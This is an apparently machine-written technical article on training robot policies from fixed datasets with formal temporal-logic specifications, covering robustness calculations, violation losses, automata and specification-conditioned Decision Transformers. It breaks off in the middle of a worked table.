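# Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning conditioned on formal specifications

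## Formal specifications, behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning

Behaviour cloning trains a policy, the function from what a robot or other agent observes to its next action, to predict the actions in recorded demonstrations. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) also trains on fixed recordings, without further interaction, but it optimises the policy to score well on an objective rather than to resemble the recordings. A formal specification is a requirement on behaviour written in a language with exact semantics, so a program can check whether a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, satisfies it. Researchers combine the three because a dataset rarely has labels for everything its users care about. Almost all the evidence so far comes from robotics and simulated control.

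In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a drone experiment that illustrates the gap between completing a task and meeting a formal requirement. They fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained model that turns images and a task instruction into robot actions, on 3,000 collision-free flights through simulated warehouses. They then tested it against formal requirements on where the drone must be, and when, which were not part of its training. Across three sets of test cases, the drone reached its targets in the right order in 90.5%, 93.9% and 89.3% of runs, but met the formal requirement in 41.3%, 50.0% and 56.8%. Because the policy was never given the requirements, the lower figures measure how often ordinary flying happens to comply, and they would differ for other formulas. The same limitation applies to any policy cloned from a dataset that has no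 labels for the requirement of interest.

The standard way to express a requirement in reinforcement learning is through a reward, a number collected at each step and summed over the run, or through a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Requirements about order and deadlines are hard to express this way. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied rewards that depend on the current step and not on the history. They considered three ways of defining a task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, a ranking of trajectories) and proved that each includes tasks that no such reward can express. One of their counterexamples has only two states and two actions. Suppose every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the three acceptable policies must all score equally well, then both actions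 must be equally good in each state, so the forbidden policy scores just as well. A reward can express this particular task under a looser test, in which acceptable policies only have to score higher than the forbidden one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for such rewards to express tasks in three classes.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

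*DexDICE* (2026) gives the usual objective for behaviour cloning. For a dataset D of state-action pairs, choose the policy π that minimises

E₍s,a₎∼D [ −log π(a|s) ],

the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. For any one state, the loss is smallest when π(a|s) equals the share of times that the dataset has action a in state s. If three demonstrators in ten cut through a restricted area from a given spot, the ideal clone cuts through it three times in ten. Nothing in the objective depends on whether the run as a whole satisfied anything.

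The share of trajectories in a dataset that satisfy a specification can be very low. *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2024) checked the trajectories in a public benchmark dataset against three formulas, which were about staying within boundaries, slowing down in time and visiting goals in order. Only 20.0%, 8.52% and 3.47% of the trajectories complied, respectively. Nobody had collected the data with those formulas in mind. A policy that reproduced the trajectories in proportion would violate each formula in at least four runs out of five.

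A second weakness of cloning is covariate shift, which is unrelated to specifications but makes them harder to meet. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the main obstacles to trusting a cloned policy. A small mistake takes the robot to a state slightly unlike those in the data, where its next prediction is a little worse, so it drifts further. Even if mistakes didn't compound in this way, a policy with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step would complete 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time. One common repair is to let the policy act, have a person take over when it strays, and record the correction. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats such interventions as a separate source of experience, aimed at the policy's own deviations. They can't be collected when learning is limited to a fixed dataset. Other imitation methods match the distribution of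 states and actions over whole runs, which helps against drift, but they still match the dataset, including its violations of the specification.

Offline RL asks for more than resemblance. In the constrained form that Guo and colleagues start from, the aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards while keeping the expected sum of costs below a threshold. Many methods do this by estimating Q(s,a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and refining the estimate with an update such as

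Q(s,a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. The trouble sits in the maximum. It runs over all actions, including those that the dataset never contains in s′. The estimates for those actions are guesses. Some of the guesses are too high, and the maximum picks out exactly those. An online agent would try the overrated action, collect a poor reward and revise the estimate, whereas an offline learner never gets the correction. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions, or deliberately lower the value of unfamiliar ones.

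Unlike cloning, value learning can join the good start of one trajectory to the good ending of another if both pass through the same state. Researchers call this stitching, and it matters a good deal when only 3% of the trajectories satisfy the formula from start to finish.

### Temporal logic and robustness

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in office 1", using the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies) and operators about time. G p means p always holds, from now on. F p means p eventually holds, now or at some later step. X p means p holds at the next step, and p U q means p holds until q becomes true, which must happen at some point. Some papers use □ for G and ◇ for F.

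Nesting these operators gets a long way quickly. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field, use an office robot as their running example. It must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once:

GF office1 ∧ GF office2 ∧ G(busy ⇒ ¬conference) ∧ F break.

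GF means "always eventually", so at every moment another visit is still to come. Practical tasks often need less. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) build specifications for many multi-part tasks from three patterns: something that must always hold, a subtask that must eventually be complete, and an order between two subtasks. They write "A before B" as ¬B U A, meaning no B until A.

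LTL can state that the robot must return, but not that it must return within four seconds, and it can't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which adds both abilities. Its smallest checkable statements, called predicates, compare a real-valued quantity with a threshold, as in "distance to the obstacle is at least one metre". Its temporal operators carry time bounds, so F[a,b] means "at some time between a and b from now". Some of the early applications were in electronics. A later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* (Maler and Ničković), specifies a signal whose magnitude must always stay below 6 and, after each trigger, must fall below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The same formula, with distance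 in place of voltage, would suit a robot arm settling into position.

The graded verdict, written ρ, is called robustness. It is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails, and its magnitude grows with the margin. Guo and colleagues give the following rules for discrete steps.

| Formula | In words | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| predicate | the quantity is on the right side of its threshold | the margin at step t |
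| ¬φ | not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ⇒ ψ | if φ then ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ at every step from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ) over those steps |
| F[a,b] φ | φ at some step from t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ) over those steps |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | φ until ψ, with ψ arriving between t+a and t+b | for each possible arrival step, the smaller of ρ(ψ) there and the lowest ρ(φ) up to then; take the maximum of these |

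"And" and "always" take a minimum because every part must hold, while "or" and "eventually" take a maximum because only one part must hold.

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, explain why the resulting number can be trusted. Using a close relative of STL, they defined robustness as how much disturbance a signal can tolerate before its verdict changes. In their example, two signals obey the rule "after falling below −10, rise above 10 within two time units", but one barely does, and a little noise would make it break the rule. They proved that the minimum-and-maximum calculation never overstates this tolerance, though it can understate it. A minimum over several predicates may compare metres with metres per second, so its size depends on the choice of units, although its sign still has a clear meaning.

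### A recovery rule, worked through

Take a vehicle moving along a line, with a position limit of 6. Over six steps its positions are 4, 5, 7, 6.5, 5.5 and 4. The rule is "whenever outside the limit, be back inside within two steps", checked at the first four steps, because the last two do not have two successors. In STL, with the steps numbered from 0, this is

G[0,3] ( ¬inside ⇒ F[1,2] inside ).

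The margin of the predicate "inside" is 6 minus the position. By the rule for implication, the value at each checked step is the largest of the current margin and the margins at the next two steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Margin | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Value with two steps allowed | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | | |
| Value with one step allowed | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | | |

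"Always" takes the minimum along the row. With two steps allowed, the robustness is 0.5, so the trajectory satisfies the rule and would still satisfy it if every position moved by less than 0.5. With one step allowed, the robustness is −0.5, so the trajectory violates the rule.

No single position determines whether a run violates the rule. The position 7 is outside the limit under both versions of the rule, but whether it leads to a violation depends on the positions that follow. Under the two-step rule, the run 4, 7, 6.5, 5, 6.5, 4 has robustness 1, because the vehicle comes back inside after two steps and later strays for only one. The same six positions in the order 4, 7, 6.5, 6.5, 5, 4 have robustness −0.5, because the vehicle spends three steps in a row outside. A cost function that adds up a separate term for each position therefore gives both runs the same total, whatever values it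 assigns.

Guo and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. One of their formulas requires a simulated robot to leave an unsafe region within five steps of entering it. To test existing offline RL methods fairly, they rewrote the costs in the dataset so that a step costs 1 when the five steps before it were all unsafe. A total cost of zero then means that the run satisfied the formula. The six methods trained on these costs satisfied it in 0% to 72% of runs. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the costs' dependence on history. The same action in the same state sometimes costs 1 and sometimes 0, depending on earlier steps that a value function of the current state leaves out. On a second task, however, which combined a boundary with a timed speed limit, one method reached 92% with rewritten costs, while the other five stayed between 30% and 53%.

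The state here lacks a small amount of memory, which an automaton can add. An automaton is a finite machine that reads a trajectory step by step and records which stage of the formula the run has reached. For the two-step rule, it only has to count consecutive steps outside the limit. The counter starts at zero, rises to one and then two while the vehicle stays outside, and resets to zero when the vehicle returns. A third consecutive step outside puts the automaton in a permanent failure state. On the worked trajectory, the counter takes the values 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0. A step to position 6.5 is acceptable if the counter was at one just before it, as it was here, but a violation if the counter was already at two. Once the learner's input includes both position and counter, a cost on single steps works again, and methods that learn values for the product of environment and automaton build on this.

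Manganaris and colleagues note that every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton. For requirements without an end, such as visiting two offices forever, the automaton accepts a run if it passes through a designated state infinitely often. No recorded dataset contains an infinite run, so several offline methods use LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences. Automata are less natural for STL. The counter above works because the rule reduces to "inside or outside" at discrete steps, which discards the margin.

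### Generating trajectories from noise

Many policies in this field are generative models, which sample a trajectory from a learned distribution instead of computing one best action. This helps when demonstrators disagree. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average action drives into the obstacle, while a generative model samples a trajectory that passes on one side.

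Diffusion models learn by corrupting recorded trajectories with varying amounts of random noise and training a network to remove it. To produce a new trajectory, they begin with pure noise and clean it up over many small steps. Flow matching gets to a similar place by a more direct route. In the form that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, use, training takes a recorded sequence of actions A and a noise sample ε of the same shape, and mixes them as

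X = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1.

A network takes X, τ, the current observation and the task as input, and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict A − ε, the direction from noise to data. At test time, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in steps. Four steps were enough on two of the benchmarks tested.

Models also differ in how much of the trajectory they generate at once. The policy of Liu, Sun and colleagues runs in closed loop. On one benchmark, it generates eight actions, executes five, then observes and plans again. Other models run in open loop, generating the whole trajectory from the first observation.

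### Satisfaction rate and Success@K

The simplest measure of success is the satisfaction rate, the share of test runs in which the formula holds. Wang and colleagues compute it by flying the drone in closed loop ten times per test case and counting the runs with robustness of at least zero. Others require robustness above zero, which changes the result only if a run's robustness is exactly zero.

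Success@K is more generous. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-TL-Action*, define it as the share of tasks for which at least one of K sampled trajectories satisfies the formula:

Success@K = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ maxⱼ ρ(τᵢⱼ) > 0 ],

where M is the number of tasks, τᵢⱼ is the j-th sample for task i, and the bracket counts 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. With large K the number can flatter a weak model. If each sample independently has a 1% chance of satisfying a task's formula, the chance that at least one of 256 does so is about 92%. With a chance of one in a thousand, 1,024 samples still give about 64%.

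Liu, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the measure as coverage, meaning whether the model can produce a satisfying trajectory at all. They pick out the successes afterwards using exact object positions from the simulator, which a robot relying on cameras would not have. On a robot-arm benchmark, their model, which sees only images of the scene, reaches 67.45% at K = 1,024, against 59.11% for a baseline that receives the exact geometry. They also report that their model can match or beat such a baseline on coverage but do worse with a single sample. A ranking at large K may therefore not hold for a robot that acts on its first plan, and Success@K figures are not directly comparable with satisfaction rates.

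### Where the specification should act

Manganaris and colleagues call offline learning with logical specifications "the most recent and shallowest development" among the work they survey, and they judge offline RL in particular underexplored. They explain that an online learner can turn a formula into feedback on whatever it tries, while the right way to combine a formula with existing demonstrations is much less obvious. *LTLDiff* (2026), on teams of robot arms, similarly notes that existing LTLf methods mostly learn by trial and error on the physical system and rarely fit offline training. The survey's two examples of offline RL both date from 2024, but several more papers appeared in the second half of 2026. Researchers have not settled where in the pipeline the specification belongs, and there are five main answers.

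One place to apply the specification is the training loss. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses the ordinary supervised loss plus a penalty for violating the formula. The advantage is that the penalty works with any model that produces a trajectory piece by piece.

Guo and colleagues instead make the degree of satisfaction a target. During training, the policy's input includes how robustly each recorded trajectory satisfied the formula, and at test time the user sets this value above zero. Trajectories that violate the formula are then useful as examples of low values, and the user can change the target without retraining. In their experiments, a small, fixed target gave the highest satisfaction rate. Asking for the most robust behaviour in the data worked less well because it conflicts with also asking for a high reward.

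Wang and colleagues argue that the formula should be an input, because requirements vary between deployments and this avoids training a separate policy for each. Liu, Sun and colleagues also drop the natural-language instruction, arguing that a short sentence often leaves order and the roles of objects implicit.

Guidance changes a trained model's samples at test time, usually by following the gradient of the robustness. The model itself stays the same, so guidance can handle a new formula without retraining. Wang and colleagues object that such methods need extra computation while the robot is running.

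The last answer is a learned value function that estimates the prospects of completing the formula from each state and stage of the formula. Manganaris and colleagues point to a 2024 method of this kind that outperformed pure cloning in simulated mazes, a block-pushing task and indoor navigation with a real four-legged robot. The main reason to prefer a value function is that it allows stitching, which means combining pieces of different runs in the dataset into a satisfying run that the dataset may not contain.

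## Adding the specification to the cloning loss

The most direct way to get a cloned policy to follow a rule is to penalise it during training for breaking the rule. The designer writes the rule as a formula once, training pushes the policy to satisfy it, and the robot then runs an ordinary network with no extra input or computation. This is useful when a rule is easy to state but hard to demonstrate. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a speed limit that applies only near fragile objects. It takes one sentence to state, but a learner might need a very large number of demonstrations to infer it. Demonstrators also make mistakes. When Innes and Ramamoorthy used remote control to make a robot pour from a cup, they often tipped the cup too early, and more demonstrations would probably have contained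 the same fault.

### The penalty and why it needs smoothing

The usual objective adds two terms:

L = L_imitation + η · L_violation.

If the policy generates a whole trajectory, the imitation loss can be the average squared distance between its points and the demonstrated ones. The violation loss is zero if the formula holds and grows with the size of the violation. For a condition a ≤ b, it is max(a − b, 0). It has the opposite sign to robustness, so "and" and "always" take the largest violation, while "or" and "eventually" take the smallest. The weight η sets how much imitation accuracy the designer will give up for compliance.

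A positive weight η on the specification term does not guarantee compliance, even at the optimum. Suppose the demonstrator went to position 7 on a line where the limit is 6. The objective for the learner's position x is (x − 7)² + η · max(x − 6, 0). With η = 1, the minimum is at x = 6.5, which still breaks the rule. With η = 2 or more, it is at x = 6, which complies but leaves no margin.

Gradient descent adds a complication. It needs to know how the loss changes when any part of the trajectory changes, and a plain minimum or maximum depends on one part only. If the margins at three steps are 0.5, 1 and 2, their minimum is 0.5, and small changes to the other two have no effect on it. Where two margins tie for smallest, the gradient isn't even defined. Most methods therefore use a smooth minimum,

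−(1/k) · log( Σᵢ exp(−k·xᵢ) ),

where a larger k means less smoothing. For the same three margins it gives the following.

| | Value | Share of the gradient at margins 0.5, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum | 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| k = 10 | about 0.499 | 99.3%, 0.7%, almost 0% |
| k = 1 | about −0.10 | 55%, 33%, 12% |

With k = 1, training can improve all three steps at once, but the negative value indicates a violation where there is none. The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum, so for "always" the error is at least on the cautious side. The smooth maximum, used for "eventually", errs in the other direction. If the margins are −0.5, −1 and −2, the smooth maximum with k = 1 is about +0.10, and the loss counts a target as reached when the robot never reached it. The error can be as large as log(n)/k for n steps, so long trajectories need a larger k than short ones.

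### Pouring and reaching on a real robot

Innes and Ramamoorthy applied this to dynamic movement primitives, which describe a motion as a damped spring pulling towards a goal, plus a learned force that bends the path. Their network takes the starting pose and the positions of objects and outputs the weights of that force. These weights determine the whole path, so Innes and Ramamoorthy can evaluate an LTL formula on it and send the gradient back to the network.

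They first tested four rules on random curves in a unit square, then ran two tasks on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In the pouring task, the PR2 held a cup of rubber ducks and had to empty it into a container. The added rule was not to tip the cup until it was close to the container. In the reaching task, the demonstration went from the edge of the table to a red cube, and the added rules were to avoid a purple bowl and visit a green cube on the way.

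| Task | Violation loss, without → with the rule in training | Imitation loss, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | 0.0695 → 0.0003 | 0.0046 → 0.0127 |
| Visit two points | 0.1257 → 0.0228 | 0.0035 → 0.0228 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0272 → 0.0002 | 0.0048 → 0.0079 |
| Keep to a speed limit | 0.0098 → 0.0090 | 0.0040 → 0.0045 |
| Pouring (PR2) | 0.0833 → 0.0038 | 0.0033 → 0.0293 |
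| Reaching (PR2) | 0.1143 → 0.0104 | 0.0059 → 0.0710 |

The violation loss falls steeply in five of the six rows. Innes and Ramamoorthy write that it almost vanished on all four curve tasks, but it fell by only 8% for the speed limit. If the loss of 0.0090 there is a plain maximum over the steps, the fastest step was typically about 60% over the limit of 0.015. The results are losses, not satisfaction rates, so we can't tell from them how often the PR2 poured without tipping early, or how many ducks it spilled.

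In the pouring task, the formula has the form "if the cup is far from the container, it must be upright". Training made the cup somewhat steadier, as expected, but it also changed the path so that the cup came near the container sooner. Once the cup is near, the rule no longer applies and the robot can copy the wobble in the demonstrations. This is a legitimate way to satisfy the formula, and it is harmless with rubber ducks. However, a designer has to consider every way of making an "if" condition false, because gradient descent will lead to whichever one increases the imitation loss least.

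Later work also combines movement primitives with temporal logic. *BT-TL-DMPs* (2025) expresses and evaluates the task in STL, and executes it with a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of modular steps. It uses the mean and variance of several demonstrations to determine how closely the primitive has to fit them.

### A loss with a machine-checked proof

Hand-written code for such a loss is easy to get wrong. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) point out that Innes and Ramamoorthy's definitions don't properly fit finite trajectories. The last step has no next step, so the "next" operator needs a special rule there. They add that Innes and Ramamoorthy's published code is incomplete and differs from the mathematics in the accompanying paper.

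The numbers in the table above also suggest a mismatch. Innes and Ramamoorthy report smoothing equivalent to k = 200 and curves of 100 points. At those settings, their formula for "always" cannot return less than log(100)/200, or about 0.023, even for a perfect trajectory, yet they report 0.0003 for avoiding an obstacle. They may have switched off the smoothing when they measured the results.

Chevallier and colleagues defined their loss for LTLf, the finite version of LTL, in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They proved that the unsmoothed loss is never negative, and that as the smoothing goes to zero, the loss tends to zero if and only if the formula holds. They also proved that the derivative used in training is correct. Isabelle then generated the code from the same definitions, which removes a step where a programmer might make a mistake. The loss works on tensors,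 the multidimensional arrays used in deep learning, which made it at least ten times faster than the group's 2022 version.

The proof covers the loss, not the trained policy, and applies to the limit of no smoothing, which training can't use. Chevallier and colleagues tried several smoothing settings on their hardest task and kept the sharpest that trained stably, again k = 200.

They trained movement primitives with five rules, such as avoiding a disc, visiting two points or looping back on the path. The imitation loss was 0.0587 without a rule and between 0.0681 and 0.0807 with one, which is 16% to 37% higher. Some increase is unavoidable when the demonstration breaks the rule, because any path that follows the rule must depart from the demonstration. The loss doesn't show how much of the increase was unavoidable.

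The violation losses ended between 0.0193 and 0.0486. Chevallier and colleagues judge from plots that most of the paths comply, though slight violations are possible because the two losses conflict. For avoiding the disc, the final value was 0.0263, and smoothing alone would account for about 0.023 of that over 100 steps. A reader therefore can't tell from this value whether the path narrowly avoids the disc or slightly enters it. Running the exact, unsmoothed check on the finished trajectory would settle this and take little compute.

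However, an exact check covers only the sampled points. In a simpler experiment, Chevallier and colleagues directly optimised a list of 50 points with one rule, to stay out of a disc. The path sped up and crossed the disc within a single time step, so no sampled point lay inside and the loss was zero. When they added limits on speed and acceleration to the formula, the path took a wide arc around the disc instead. A formula for a sampled trajectory therefore has to limit how far the robot can move between samples.

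Complicated formulas are also slow to evaluate. To make a path visit four points in order, Chevallier and colleagues nested four "eventually" operators, which can require up to t⁴ evaluations for t steps. Splitting the rule into two, each ordering one pair of points, reduces this to 2t². At 100 steps, that is 20,000 evaluations instead of 100 million. In one comparison, the nested version took over 70 times as long per training iteration. The split rule is weaker because it permits other orders, and when the points along the path could move freely, the path sometimes visited the four targets in the wrong order. With movement primitives, the order was consistently right, apparently because they tend to produce smooth curves. Because the shortcut depended on how the trajectory was represented, it may not work with other policies.

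### When steps have no margins

All of these losses are based on a distance or a speed. Many tasks instead have rules about discrete steps, such as washing a vegetable before cooking it, and each step is either done or not done. Xie, Zhou and Soh (2021), in *Embedding Symbolic Temporal Knowledge into Deep Sequential Models*, note that for such rules Innes and Ramamoorthy's loss amounts to a true-or-false check and has no useful gradient.

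Their method, T-LEAF, learns a substitute for the missing distance. It converts the formula into an automaton, and a graph neural network maps the automaton and a sequence of steps to points in the same vector space. Training places formulas near the sequences that satisfy them and away from those that don't. The penalty is the squared distance between the formula's point and the predicted sequence's point.

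The drawback is that the penalty becomes an approximation. Xie and colleagues tested how well a classifier could tell from the two points whether a sequence satisfied a formula. It was right 83% of the time for simple formulas, 78% for moderate ones and 67% for complex ones. When they used the formula's syntax graph instead of its automaton, it was right only 50% to 56% of the time, which is little better than guessing. A policy could therefore reach a low penalty on a complex formula without satisfying it. The proof by Chevallier and colleagues rules this out for their own loss in the limit.

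It still helped somewhat as a training signal. When models were trained to recognise the steps in cooking videos, it improved the accuracy of predicted actions by 3.3% to 3.4% on average. In a simulated cooking task, policies learned faster with it than with a plain true-or-false check, but ended at about the same performance. The learner could also interact with the simulator in that task, so the result is weak evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

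### From training trajectories to later behaviour

The main objection to this approach is that a low penalty on training trajectories doesn't show that the policy will satisfy the formula in the states it later visits. Innes and Ramamoorthy concede that, even in the best case, their guarantee covers only the training inputs. In *Temporal Logic Imitation*, Wang, Figueroa and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection to earlier methods that used formulas as loss terms or rewards.

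One approach is to search for failures during training. For each demonstration, Innes and Ramamoorthy looked for an input within 0.01 of the original in every coordinate that would make the current network break the rule as badly as possible, then trained on that input. They compared the results on 20 unseen inputs per task.

| Rule | Violation loss without the rule | With the rule, training inputs only | With the search for failures |
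|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two points | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Keep to a speed limit | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, and the search adds only a little except when the task is to stay within a band, where the search cut the remaining loss by about 90%. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that few of the training curves left the band, so ordinary training had little to learn from. On the obstacle task, a good part of the loss remained on new inputs even with the search, although the same penalty had nearly eliminated it on single demonstrations.

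The search varies where the objects and the robot start, but it doesn't cover what happens if the robot slips halfway along the path. If the policy chooses one action at a time, a single recorded step also isn't enough to evaluate the formula. Evaluating the penalty on the policy's own behaviour requires running the policy or predicting the results of its actions with a model of the robot.

*Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung and Pavone, 2022) uses a model to simulate a car. The car must slow down inside one region and stay there for eight time steps, then move to a goal and remain there at low speed, while always avoiding an obstacle. The network receives the trajectory so far because whether the car may leave the first region depends on how long it has been there. During training, the network drives the car under random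 disturbances, and the STL penalty applies to the resulting runs. The penalty counts violations in full but gives only 1% weight to satisfying the specification by a wider margin, so training concentrates on failing runs. Between rounds, Leung and Pavone sample new starting positions and layouts and add those where the car fails to the training set.

Here the formula is the main objective and imitation supports it. A person recorded 32 demonstrations by driving the simulated car with a game controller. Optimising robustness alone, which the Logic-VLA experiments also tried, got stuck in a poor solution. The car always passed the obstacle on the right, so it couldn't reach the first region when that region was on the left. With the demonstrations, it learned to pass on either side.

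In 100 random trials, the car satisfied the formula 48% of the time when it followed a plan fixed at the start, and 91% when the network chose each action from the trajectory so far. The same network produced both results, so the penalty it reached in training can't explain the difference. Leung and Pavone then allowed a few gradient steps during driving whenever the network predicted a violation. This raised the rate to 100%, although with only 100 trials the true failure rate could still be around 3%. In one layout beyond the range of the training data, robustness was −0.29 without these corrections and 0.42 with up to three gradient steps at a time.

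The corrections remove part of the loss's original appeal. The car has to simulate the rest of its run at each time step, which took about 100 milliseconds, and it needs the formula and an accurate model on board. Leung and Pavone offer no formal guarantee, with or without the corrections.

Wang, Figueroa and colleagues get a guarantee by keeping the formula out of the loss. They divide a task into modes, stages the robot's sensors can tell apart. When the task is scooping soup, for example, the spoon is empty, touching the soup, carrying soup or at its destination. An automaton built from an LTL formula selects the next mode, and a separate policy for each mode, cloned offline from at most three demonstrations, carries out the motion. If someone knocks the soup off the spoon, the automaton returns the robot to the scooping mode.

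If the motion keeps leaving a mode too early, the robot loops forever, and the automaton can't prevent this. The demonstrations don't show the boundaries between modes, so the robot learns them online. After each unexpected exit, it adds a flat barrier at the last point inside the mode and then bends its motion to avoid crossing there. Manganaris and colleagues describe this combination of offline cloning and online refinement as the more recent direction for cloning with temporal logic.

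Wang, Figueroa and colleagues compared an ordinary neural-network clone with a stable policy, whose mathematical form ensures that every path ends at the goal. They measured each policy's success at reaching the end of a single mode from increasingly disturbed starting positions.

| Policy | No disturbance | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network clone | 88.9% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| Neural-network clone with learned boundaries | 91.9% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
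| Stable policy | 100% | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| Stable policy with learned boundaries | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The barriers kept the neural-network clone inside the mode, but it sometimes came to rest in the wrong place. The stable policy needed only four barriers. On a real robot arm, six people disturbed the soup task over 30 trials, and the arm eventually succeeded in every trial.

Wang, Figueroa and colleagues prove that their system eventually satisfies the LTL formula. The proof assumes that every mode is a convex region, that the sensors detect every change of mode perfectly, and that there are finitely many disturbances, none of which pushes the robot into a mode absent from the demonstrations. The guarantee is only eventual because the robot finds a boundary by crossing it, so it has to make each kind of mistake once before it can avoid it. That is tolerable when the mistake is spilling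 soup, but the method would not suit a rule against hitting people, where even the first violation must be prevented.

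## Conditioning the policy on how well the specification is satisfied

A penalty in the loss needs whole trajectories from the policy, or a simulation of them. The trajectories in a dataset are already complete, so a program can compute the exact robustness value of each one before training, without a model of the robot. These values don't need smoothing, because no gradient passes through the formula. Guo and colleagues give them to the policy as an input, so that the user can request a high value at test time.

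Filtered cloning is a simpler alternative that trains only on trajectories that satisfy the formula, but it would discard more than 96% of the data in the hardest setting that Guo and colleagues tested. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) gave the original argument for keeping the other trajectories. Actions that led to a mediocre result are perfect demonstrations of how to get that result, so a policy that takes the result as an input can learn from every trajectory by ordinary supervised learning.

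### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did this for rewards, using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. For each step t of a recorded run, they compute the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

The network learns to predict the recorded action from the last K steps, each consisting of a return-to-go, a state and an action. At test time, the user supplies a target return in place of the first return-to-go. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received, so a target of 80 becomes 77 after a reward of 3. The method does not learn a value function. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as closer to conditional behaviour cloning and warns that it is limited by its dataset.

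One experiment by Chen and colleagues resembles a temporal-logic task. An agent passes through three rooms, and reaching the door in the last room counts only if it picked up a key in the first. The training data were random walks.

| Method | Success from 1,000 runs | Success from 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Cloning successful runs only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
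| Value-based offline RL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning all runs | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Knowing how each run ended made a large difference, but filtering on that knowledge worked about as well as conditioning on it. Filtering also roughly matched conditioning on eight simulated control datasets, where the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7. Conditioning did better on Atari games with small datasets, scoring 267.5 in Breakout against 28.5 for cloning the best 10%. This is encouraging for formal specifications, because runs that satisfy them are often scarce.

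### A budget for violations

A safety requirement needs a second target. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added a cost-to-go input, so that a user can ask for a return of 80 with a cost of at most 10. Adding this input alone did not produce safe policies, as the average cost across five simulated robot tasks was 4.4 times the limit.

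The two targets can conflict. If no recorded run reached a reward of 80 within the cost limit, the network has not been trained on such a request and may miss either target. For each of a set of impossible requests, Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore took the highest-reward run within the cost limit, relabelled it with the impossible targets and added it to the dataset. This trains the network to fall short on reward rather than exceed the cost limit. The average cost was 1.54 times the limit without these examples and 0.72 times the limit with them. Filtered cloning also stayed within the limit on all five tasks, but its average reward was lower, at 71 against 83.

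*CORMA* (2026), which handles several constraints at once, builds on the same cost-to-go and the same subtraction after each step.

### Why robustness needs a different kind of target

Guo and colleagues' specification-conditioned Decision Transformer (SDT) replaces the cost-to-go with two robustness values at each step. The prefix value is the robustness of the run from its start to the current step, and the suffix value is the robustness from the current step to the end.

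The vehicle from the earlier worked example has positions 4, 5, 7, 6.5, 5.5 and 4, and the rule is now the simpler "always stay within the limit of 6".

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Prefix | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
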